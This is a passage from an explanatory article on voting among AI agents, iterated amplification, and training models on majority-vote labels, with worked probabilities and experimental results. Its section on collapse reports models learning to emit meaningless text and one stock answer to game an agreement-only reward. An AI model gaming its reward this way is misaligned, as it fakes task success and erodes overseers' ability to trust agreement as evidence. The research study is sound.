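3. The system keeps collecting replies until one answer has k more votes than any other.
4. The winning position goes to the next agent.

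To estimate how reliable this is, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all wrong replies to a question are the same. If a reply is right with probability p, which must be above one half, the vote chooses the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose each vote is independently right with probability p, and voting stops when either the right or the wrong answer is k votes ahead. The odds that the right answer wins are then (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and vice versa, turns any sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead into one that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same however long the vote lasts, so it is also the overall odds that the right answer wins.

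Raising this probability to the power of the number of moves gives the chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error. For p = 0.999, the results are:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of error per move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Requiring a lead of one more vote makes an error on any one move about a thousand times less likely, so the task can be about a thousand times longer at the same overall risk. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the legend behind the puzzle, monks move 64 disks, which takes about 18 billion billion moves. By the formula, a lead of seven votes would give them a 98% chance of finishing without an error. The agents' accuracy affects the required lead more than the length of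 the task does. If each reply were right only 90% of the time, even the twenty-disk puzzle would need a lead of eight.

### Why the steps should be small

An agent could also make several moves in one reply, which would reduce the number of votes. But two replies then count as the same answer only if every move in them matches, and long replies are less likely to be right throughout. With m moves per reply, the expected cost is roughly proportional to

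s × k / (pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1)),

where s is the total number of moves. The term pᵐ⁻¹ makes the cost grow exponentially with m. For p = 0.999 and a fixed lead, this gives:

| Moves per reply | Chance that a whole reply is right | Cost, compared with one move per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 1.1 times |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 2.7 times |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | about 22,000 times |

Asking for a hundred moves per reply would cost little more than asking for one. The cost starts to rise steeply at around a thousand moves, where the average reply contains one error, so for a less accurate agent the rise would start at fewer moves. The calculation also assumes that an agent is as accurate on the thousandth move of a reply as on the first. This favours long replies, because models tend to become less reliable as the text they have to track gets longer.

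### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often various models got single moves wrong. Small models without extended reasoning were about as accurate as more advanced ones, so the researchers chose gpt-4.1-mini, which they expected to be the cheapest commercial option. When a move had to lead by three votes to be accepted, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most moves needed only the first three votes.

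Discarding suspicious replies mattered mainly because bad replies tended to fall on the same moves. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, but they were too rare to change the average error rate much. However, when the program allowed long replies and repaired badly formatted ones instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would produce.

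One move took 18 votes. The system lists the disks on each peg with the top disk last, and some agents read one list from the wrong end. They thought the top disk was 14 instead of 2, so they illegally put disk 13 on that peg. Some wrote 13 at the start of the list and others at the end. The system counted these as two different answers, which split the votes for the same mistake, and the right answer eventually won.

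The result shows that a system can carry out a plan reliably, but not that it can find one. The researchers supplied the decomposition that made the task possible, along with the strategy, which is to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn and make the only other legal move in between. In Christiano's terms, the votes amplified reliability. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program could solve the puzzle directly.

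A preliminary experiment gave more of the planning to the agents. To multiply two large numbers, some agents proposed ways of splitting the problem, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this for the parts. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But multiplication has a single right answer, which makes the votes easy to count.

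Many tasks have correct answers that can be written in different ways. Two correct programs, for example, rarely look alike, so a vote counts them as different answers. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that a vote among five samples improved the score by only 2.0 points on a set of programming problems and 0.5 points on a test of function calling. To vote at every step of such a task, a system would first need a way to recognise equivalent answers, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model for this.

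### Moves that the agents usually get wrong

MAKER's formula uses one accuracy for every step, and an average can hide a step on which most replies are wrong. Suppose replies are right 99.9% of the time on 167 of a task's 168 moves, but only 40% of the time on the other. The average accuracy is 99.5%, for which the formula predicts a 99.998% success rate with a lead of three votes. The true rate is about 23%, because the vote on the hard move usually goes wrong. Increasing the lead to ten lowers the true rate to about 2%.

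Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such moves in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. Equal numbers of red and blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty cell between them, and have to change sides by sliding or jumping. As in MAKER, the researchers supplied the strategy, asked for one move at a time and let the vote run until one answer was three ahead. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle in 50 attempts:

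| Checkers per side | Moves | No vote | Vote at every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% |

On the Towers of Hanoi, the same model's error rate was at most 8% on any move with up to twelve disks, which helps explain why voting worked so well there. In Checkers Jumping with twelve or more checkers per side, it was wrong more than half the time on a few moves, and extra votes can't correct those errors. Correlated errors between agents cause a similar problem, leaving a majority vote with what *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calls a "nonzero error limit".

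The model's usual mistake was to choose the right move but leave out a checker when writing down a long row of the same colour. Towers of Hanoi is easier in this respect because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but did not test this.

They also left out MAKER's rule for discarding replies, and doubted that it would catch errors of this kind. The rule might do better than they expected, because in MAKER's Hanoi experiment the program rejected any position in which the twenty disks did not each appear exactly once. A similar check for Checkers Jumping would reject every board with a missing checker before the vote. Their experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on votes alone, but weaker evidence against MAKER as a whole.

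Pushkin and Abbé's own solution, LEAD, gives the agents more context on difficult moves. The system first collects several separate replies and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, it asks for sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before. It discards sequences that contradict the move already made and takes a vote on what the others give for the current move. GPT-5.2 got one hard move right half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier.

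With LEAD, o4-mini solved the puzzle in every attempt with eleven checkers per side and in 56% of attempts with twelve. With twelve, LEAD used 5.6 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.3 million for ordinary voting. LEAD also depends on at least one reply disagreeing. With seventeen checkers per side, GPT-5.2's replies agreed on a wrong answer so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to collect 70 replies per move to find disagreement, after which the system succeeded in 80% of attempts.

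The hard moves differed from model to model, so a panel of different models might correctly make moves that repeated samples of a single model get wrong. Pushkin and Abbé suggest this but do not test it.

### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

In a puzzle, voting at each step and voting at the end are two ways of looking for the same answer. When a conclusion depends on several separate judgements, the choice between them can change the answer even if nobody changes their mind. List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, gives the example of a university committee that will grant tenure only to someone who is excellent at both teaching and research:

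| Member | Excellent at teaching? | Excellent at research? | Tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | no | yes | no |
| C | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The candidate gets tenure if the committee votes on teaching and research separately and draws the conclusion from the results, but not if it votes only on tenure. Each member is consistent, but the three majority verdicts contradict one another. In 1986, the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described this problem as it arises in courts, and the philosopher Philip Pettit later named the general form the *discursive dilemma*.

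A better way of counting the votes can't remove the problem entirely. List and Pettit proved the first of many general theorems about it in 2002. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives a version by Dietrich and List for problems like the tenure case. It covers procedures that accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, always return a complete and consistent group opinion, decide each question only from the votes on that question, and respect unanimous votes. The only such procedures copy the opinions of one fixed member. The theorem doesn't apply to voting on the premises, because that procedure ignores what the members think about the conclusion.

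A system of AI agents faces the same choice. If a meta-agent splits a question and takes a vote on each part, it votes on the premises. If every agent answers the whole question and the system counts the final answers, it votes on the conclusion. Suppose there are three agents, each independently right about each of two premises with probability 0.7, and the conclusion is true only if both premises are. The table shows how often each method reaches the right conclusion:

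| True premises | One agent | Vote on the premises | Vote on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49% | 61% | 49% |
| One | 79% | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 91% | 95% | 98% |

When both premises are true, an agent has to accept both to reach the right conclusion, which happens with probability 0.7², or 49%. Each agent is therefore slightly more likely to be wrong than right about the conclusion, and adding agents makes a vote on it less accurate. If the agents vote on each premise instead, each agent is right 70% of the time, and the result becomes nearly certain to be right as the number of agents grows. For a vote on the conclusion to improve with more agents in this case, each agent must be right about each premise with probability above √0.5, or about 0.71. With ten premises, the threshold rises to 0.93.

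When only one premise is true, the right conclusion is "no", and voting on the conclusion works better than voting on the premises. An agent wrongly accepts the conclusion only if it is right about the true premise and wrong about the false one, which happens 21% of the time, and the group errs only if at least two of the three agents do this. A vote on the premises can go wrong more easily because a different pair of agents can form the majority for each premise, as in the tenure example.

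*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) proves that, in this kind of model, voting on the premises is best if wrongly accepting the conclusion is as bad as wrongly rejecting it. In the three-agent example, if both premises are true as often as just one is, voting on the conclusion is better if a wrong acceptance is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a wrong rejection. So when agents are deciding whether a system is safe to release, and it is safe only if it passes two separate tests, a vote on the overall verdict may be better.

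The calculation assumes that an agent's errors on the two premises are unrelated, and that the meta-agent has identified the right premises. If the meta-agent leaves out a premise, the vote on the premises can't account for it, but agents who answer the whole question still may. List gives a related example in which lawmakers all want to protect a natural habitat, each for a different reason that would be enough on its own. A majority rejects each reason, so a vote on the reasons rejects a policy that everyone supports.

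Grouping the agents can change the result even when there is only one question. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes nine workers who report either directly to a supervisor or through three leads with three workers each. Suppose two of the groups vote two to one for "yes", and all three workers in the last group vote "no". Two of the three leads report "yes", so "yes" wins with four of the nine votes. If each worker is independently right 70% of the time, the direct vote is right 90% of the time and the grouped vote 88%. The leads can avoid this loss by reporting how many of their workers voted "yes" instead of a verdict, so that the supervisor can count all nine votes.

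## What happens when a model is trained on the ensemble's answers?

An ensemble or a meta-agent has to repeat all its work for every new question. Training a single model on the system's answers, which is called distillation, avoids this. The new model can then replace the old one inside the system, which should give better answers to train on in the next round. Repeating amplification and distillation in this way is called *iterated amplification*.

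### The training loop

In the version by Christiano and colleagues, a person H splits a question into parts and copies of the model X answer them. X starts by answering at random, so this combined system is at first no better than H alone. X first learns to copy H's answers to questions H can handle unaided. H can then use X's replies to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too, so at each stage X imitates a system a little better than itself.

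Training takes far more answers than a person could give, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate the person. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers some questions with X's help, and the system records every decision H makes.
2. H′ learns to predict those decisions.
3. H′ and X answer many more questions without the person.
4. X learns to give the resulting answers directly.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learned in a similar way. A search through possible moves improved on the neural network's first choice, and the network learned to imitate the search. But the rules of a game determine who won, while iterated amplification has no outside score, so the only standard for a good answer is how the person splits questions and combines the replies.

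X doesn't have to split questions the way its teachers did. It may find a quicker method that treats the problem as a whole, but then it produces no sub-questions and replies for a person to check.

### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy tasks, with a hand-coded program in place of the person. In one task, X was given a rule that sends each of 64 items to another place in the set, and had to find where an item ends up after the rule is applied up to 63 times. The other tasks were to evaluate a chain of definitions, add up a function's values, find a distance in a network and find which tree a point belongs to.

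To find where an item lands after 40 applications, the program queries X for where it lands after 20, then for where that second item lands after 20 more. The program can look up single applications, so it can handle two or three without X. Once X has learned those cases, the system can handle four to seven applications, then eight to fifteen, and so on.

Some of the decompositions included checks. In the network task, the program collected two candidates for the first step of a path, discarded any that wasn't connected to the starting point, and kept the closer one if both were connected. If the replies were inconsistent, it abstained by returning a question mark.

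With amplification, X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question, because the system had to produce the answers as well as learn from them. But it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 example decompositions per task from outside, whereas training on correct answers required tens of millions of examples. X still practised on a huge number of questions, which the system answered itself.

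Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model can learn the messy decompositions people would use. The tasks also had answers that a program could compute, whereas amplification is meant for tasks where nobody has such a program. The training questions covered all the sub-questions that came up, which designers would have to arrange for a real task.

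### How errors pass to the next round

In the task with 64 items, X was always less accurate than the system it imitated. Its errors then affected harder questions, because each harder question needs at least two correct replies from the level below. If imitation adds a new 1% error at each level and all errors are independent, X's accuracy at level d is 0.99^(2ᵈ − 1), or 99%, 97%, 93%, 86% and 73% over five levels.

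The losses in the experiment were milder, with only a slight drop from one level to the next. One likely reason is that a model can learn the general rule behind its training answers without copying every mistake in them. This works better when the mistakes are scattered than when they follow a pattern.

### When the combined system is only a vote

Suppose the combined system is just a vote among three copies, on questions with two possible answers. If each copy is right with probability p, Condorcet's calculation gives the vote an accuracy of

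p²(3 − 2p).

If the model learns to reproduce the vote's answers exactly, this becomes its new p. The last column uses the earlier mixed set of questions, half at 0.9 and half at 0.4.

| Rounds of training | Starting at 0.6 | Starting at 0.4 | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.662 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.284 | 0.641 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.197 | 0.598 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0.101 | 0.550 |
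| 5 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.514 |

Training on votes makes the model more likely to give the answer it already gives most often. On the mixed set, accuracy rises slightly and then falls, as it did when more agents joined a single vote. Three rounds of training amount to nested majority votes among 27 copies of the original model, and a plain majority of the 27 would do a little better. Training therefore removes the need for 27 calls but adds no information about which answer is right.

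Researchers usually reward a model for each response that matches the most common answer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate the effect for one question. If the model fully adapted to this reward, each round of training would multiply the odds of the most common answer by a constant. The constant is larger when the training does less to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. If it is 2, an answer with a probability of 40% rises to 57% after one round and 73% after two. They prove that with more rounds the probability approaches 1, whether the answer is right or wrong.

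Larger votes don't help, because they only make the model's favoured answer more likely to win. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case of two possible answers. In that case, if the model's accuracy on every question is at least 20 percentage points away from 50%, a vote over 64 samples already brings the share of wrong labels within 0.6 points of the share of questions on which the model favours the wrong answer.

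But the proof by He and colleagues assumes that the most common answer to a question never changes during training. A model learns from many questions at once, and what it learns from one question may change its answer to another.

### Large gains without any labels

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a test's questions without showing them the answers. For each question, the model wrote 64 responses, and the most common answer was treated as correct. The model was then rewarded for responses that gave that answer. The table shows how often a single response was right before and after training. AMC and AIME are American mathematics contests, and AMC is the easier of the two.

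| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before | After | Qwen3-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% | 26.9% | 46.7% |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% | 82.3% | 89.3% |
| GPQA | 29.1% | 27.7% | 48.1% | 53.0% |

Some of these gains may come from models learning to finish their answers within the 3,072-token limit. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller model's average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 while its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. On the hardest problems, its accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

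After training, a single response was also right more often than a vote among the original model's responses. On AMC, the smaller model's single responses scored more than 20 points higher than its original vote. Shorter answers don't obviously explain this. If training only made the model more likely to give the answer it already gave most often to each question, its single responses could not be more accurate than the original vote.

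Zuo and colleagues suggest that a wrong label can still produce many correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 7, and eight responses give 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9. The vote makes 2 the label, so the three responses with that answer wrongly receive a reward. The other five are also wrong, and they correctly receive none. At the start of training on AIME 2024, 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

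The 92% figure makes the training signal look better than it is. In the example, training encourages only a wrong answer. If one response had said 7, training would have discouraged it. Correct rewards of this kind can't explain how the model comes to favour the right answer to that question.

### How other questions can correct a wrong vote

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step adds up the changes computed from a batch of questions, 256 in their main runs, and applies the total to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The paper estimates that a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it, so a wrong label has little effect on how the model answers that question. In the first batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the step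 still made a correct response more likely on 82% of them.

Wrong labels do more harm when they push the model in the same direction. Unrelated errors mostly cancel when the system adds up the batch, while correct labels reinforce one another because good reasoning has something in common across questions. To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the correct rewards and compared the direction of the resulting training step with that of a step based on correct rewards. Their measure is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and negative for opposing ones.

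| Share of rewards reversed | At random | By a shared rule about length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The measure is an estimate, so it can slightly exceed 1. The shared rule marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. With 30% of rewards reversed, this rule turned the step slightly away from the correct direction, while random reversals left the direction intact. The errors of real majority votes behaved like random reversals in all five models that Wilson and colleagues examined.

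They also trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and tested it on 134 hard problems it hadn't trained on. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training on votes, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh samples alone would have changed. Only 4.4% of the majorities that had been right became wrong.

A wrong majority can therefore become right without anyone checking that question. The vote calculation doesn't account for this because it treats questions separately. The correction still depends on the model being right, or wrong in unrelated ways, on most of the other questions. Training on correct answers also worked better than training on votes. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of a 64-way vote from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% after training on votes.

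He and colleagues give a smaller example, using a reward for the model's confidence instead of a vote. They trained a model on single problems where the response with the highest reward was usually wrong, and it began to solve two other problems it had got wrong before. But those two problems had also improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were favourable cases. When the model trained on 25 problems one at a time, its standard answer went from wrong to right on only two of them, and from right to wrong on one.

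### Collapse into agreement

Longer training runs usually end with worse results. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on votes and tested it on contests it hadn't seen. With two of their three training sets, its best accuracy roughly matched what training on correct answers achieved. With the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final score from training on correct answers, and then collapsed.

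When the model collapsed, the share of responses that agreed with the vote jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This maximizes a reward that measures only agreement, since identical answers always win the vote.

The vote calculation predicts that the model will become certain of a separate answer to each question, many of them right. It doesn't predict that the model will settle on a single stock answer, which destroys the right answers too. This outcome fits the explanation by Wilson and colleagues because it is the kind of shared error that doesn't cancel across a batch, although their own runs were too short to reach this stage. Over the nine steps they examined to test this explanation, errors from the votes were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

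Later work suggests that collapse is common. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO and tuned the settings to make training as stable as possible, but accuracy still collapsed at around 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared several models and subjects over long runs, and training on votes stayed stable only when a model specialised in mathematics was trained on mathematics problems. These studies used only small models and didn't test whether a frontier model would stay stable for longer.

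The collapse may be less damaging than it looks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that a collapsed model can still reason in an orderly way before giving a wrong but consistent final answer, and that its scores on programming and general knowledge were similar before and after the collapse. But Shafayat and colleagues found that the text before the final answer had become meaningless, so the damage seems to vary.

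A model is less likely to collapse when it trains on a small set of problems. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Once the model gives the same answer to a problem every time, all its responses earn the same reward, and training on that problem has no further effect. A large set keeps supplying new problems, so the model can always gain reward by giving a stock answer.

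They also found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse on DAPO:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could identify with correct answers to just 1% of the problems.
- They took all the votes from the original model before training began, so the model couldn't influence its own labels.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, selected by how strongly the original model's responses agreed.

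The model trained on the easy problems reached about the same accuracy as one trained on correct answers to the whole set. Of the three methods, only early stopping used outside information. The other two keep the model from exploiting the vote, but they can't identify which of its confident answers are wrong.

### Adding a check from outside

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds outside evidence to the vote. A second model turns each response into a short program that repeats its calculations. If the program's output matches the response's final answer, the response gets extra votes. Suppose five responses agree on a wrong answer and three give the right one. If only the right ones pass the check and each then counts as two votes, the right answer wins by six to five.

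For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.8% with plain votes to 20.8%. On MATH-500, where fewer majority answers were wrong to begin with, accuracy rose only from 73.0% to 74.6%. The check can confirm a calculation, but it will also confirm a wrong answer if the program repeats the same misunderstanding of the problem. Better checking models gave better results.

Decomposition can also reverse a wrong majority, because it can produce an answer that no copy produces alone, as with the sum of eight numbers, and the model can then learn that answer.

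### Training the solver and the aggregator together

When training problems have answers that a program or a judge can check, an aggregator can learn to pick out a correct answer that only a minority of the solutions reach. AggLM learned to do this with solutions from a solver that didn't change. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, train the solver and aggregator together in ParaGator. They point out that a solver trained alone isn't trained to write for another stage, so it may write the same solution many times. And an aggregator trained on another solver's solutions gets different ones when it is used.

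The reward for the solver stage depends on whether at least one of its k solutions is right (the group's oracle accuracy), while the reward for the aggregator stage depends on whether its single final answer is right.

Suppose a solver has two methods, each of which works on a different half of the problems, and it can't tell which method a problem needs. If it writes eight solutions to each problem, their average accuracy is 50% whether it uses one method for all eight or each method for four. But using one method produces a right solution for only half of the problems, while using both produces one for every problem. A reward for average accuracy is the same either way, and a reward for matching the majority favours using one method. Only the reward for the whole group encourages the solver to use both.

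High oracle accuracy is useful only if the aggregator can find the right solution, so the second reward is also necessary. Aggarwal and colleagues report that the combination outperformed existing parallel reasoning methods on competition mathematics and science.

The approach relies on accurate checking, which is difficult when the answer is a formula or a matrix that can be written in many ways. Aggarwal and colleagues examined 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and the language model o3 disagreed about whether an answer was right, and found that o3 was correct in 94%. A solver trained with the rule-based checker would have missed rewards for right answers written in an unexpected form, or received rewards for wrong answers.

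### Several weak supervisors

In the experiments on votes, a model learns from copies of itself. An overseer may instead have several weaker models or people to judge a stronger model's work. Wilson and colleagues' analysis suggests when adding supervisors would help.

Suppose each supervisor marks responses as right or wrong and makes random mistakes 30% of the time. The average training step then points in the correct direction but is only 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40% as large as it would be without mistakes. A majority vote among three independent supervisors is wrong 21.6% of the time, which raises the size to about 57%. The vote speeds up learning, but even a single supervisor would eventually train the model correctly, so the model can become more accurate than its supervisor.

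If all the supervisors share a habit, such as trusting short answers, the vote preserves it and the model learns it. In the test with the length rule, a shared error in 20% of the rewards did far more damage than random errors in 30%. So, as in a vote among models, having varied supervisors matters more than having many. Wilson and colleagues created these errors artificially, so the test doesn't show how similar real supervisors' mistakes are.

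### Does the trained model stay reliable?

Distillation seems to preserve ordinary accuracy fairly well. In the runs by Wilson and colleagues, training on votes raised the accuracy of a single response on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, close to the 26.2 points gained by training on correct answers. The accuracy of a 64-way vote rose by only 2.6 points, so the model had mainly learned to give in one response the answers it could previously reach only by voting.

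Very low failure rates are harder to preserve. Suppose one copy fails on 1% of decisions, and an approval vote of the kind used for reliability amplification reduces this to 0.03%. If imitation adds failures on 0.1% of decisions, the trained model fails on about 0.13%, more than four times as often as the system it copied. Another round of voting and training lowers the rate to just over 0.1%. Further rounds can't bring it below 0.1%, because imitation adds that much each time.

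Voting once more after the last round of training may not remove these failures, because all the copies share the mistakes learned in training.

Such failures are also hard to detect. If a tester checks 10,000 of the trained model's answers and finds no failures, the true failure rate could be one in a million, but it could also be as high as three in ten thousand.

Training on votes also makes disagreement less useful as a warning. Suppose each copy starts with a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, and the system answers only if three copies agree. The copies agree on the wrong answer 22% of the time before training and 73% of the time after four rounds of the training in the table. An overseer who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would then accept most of the wrong answers to that question.
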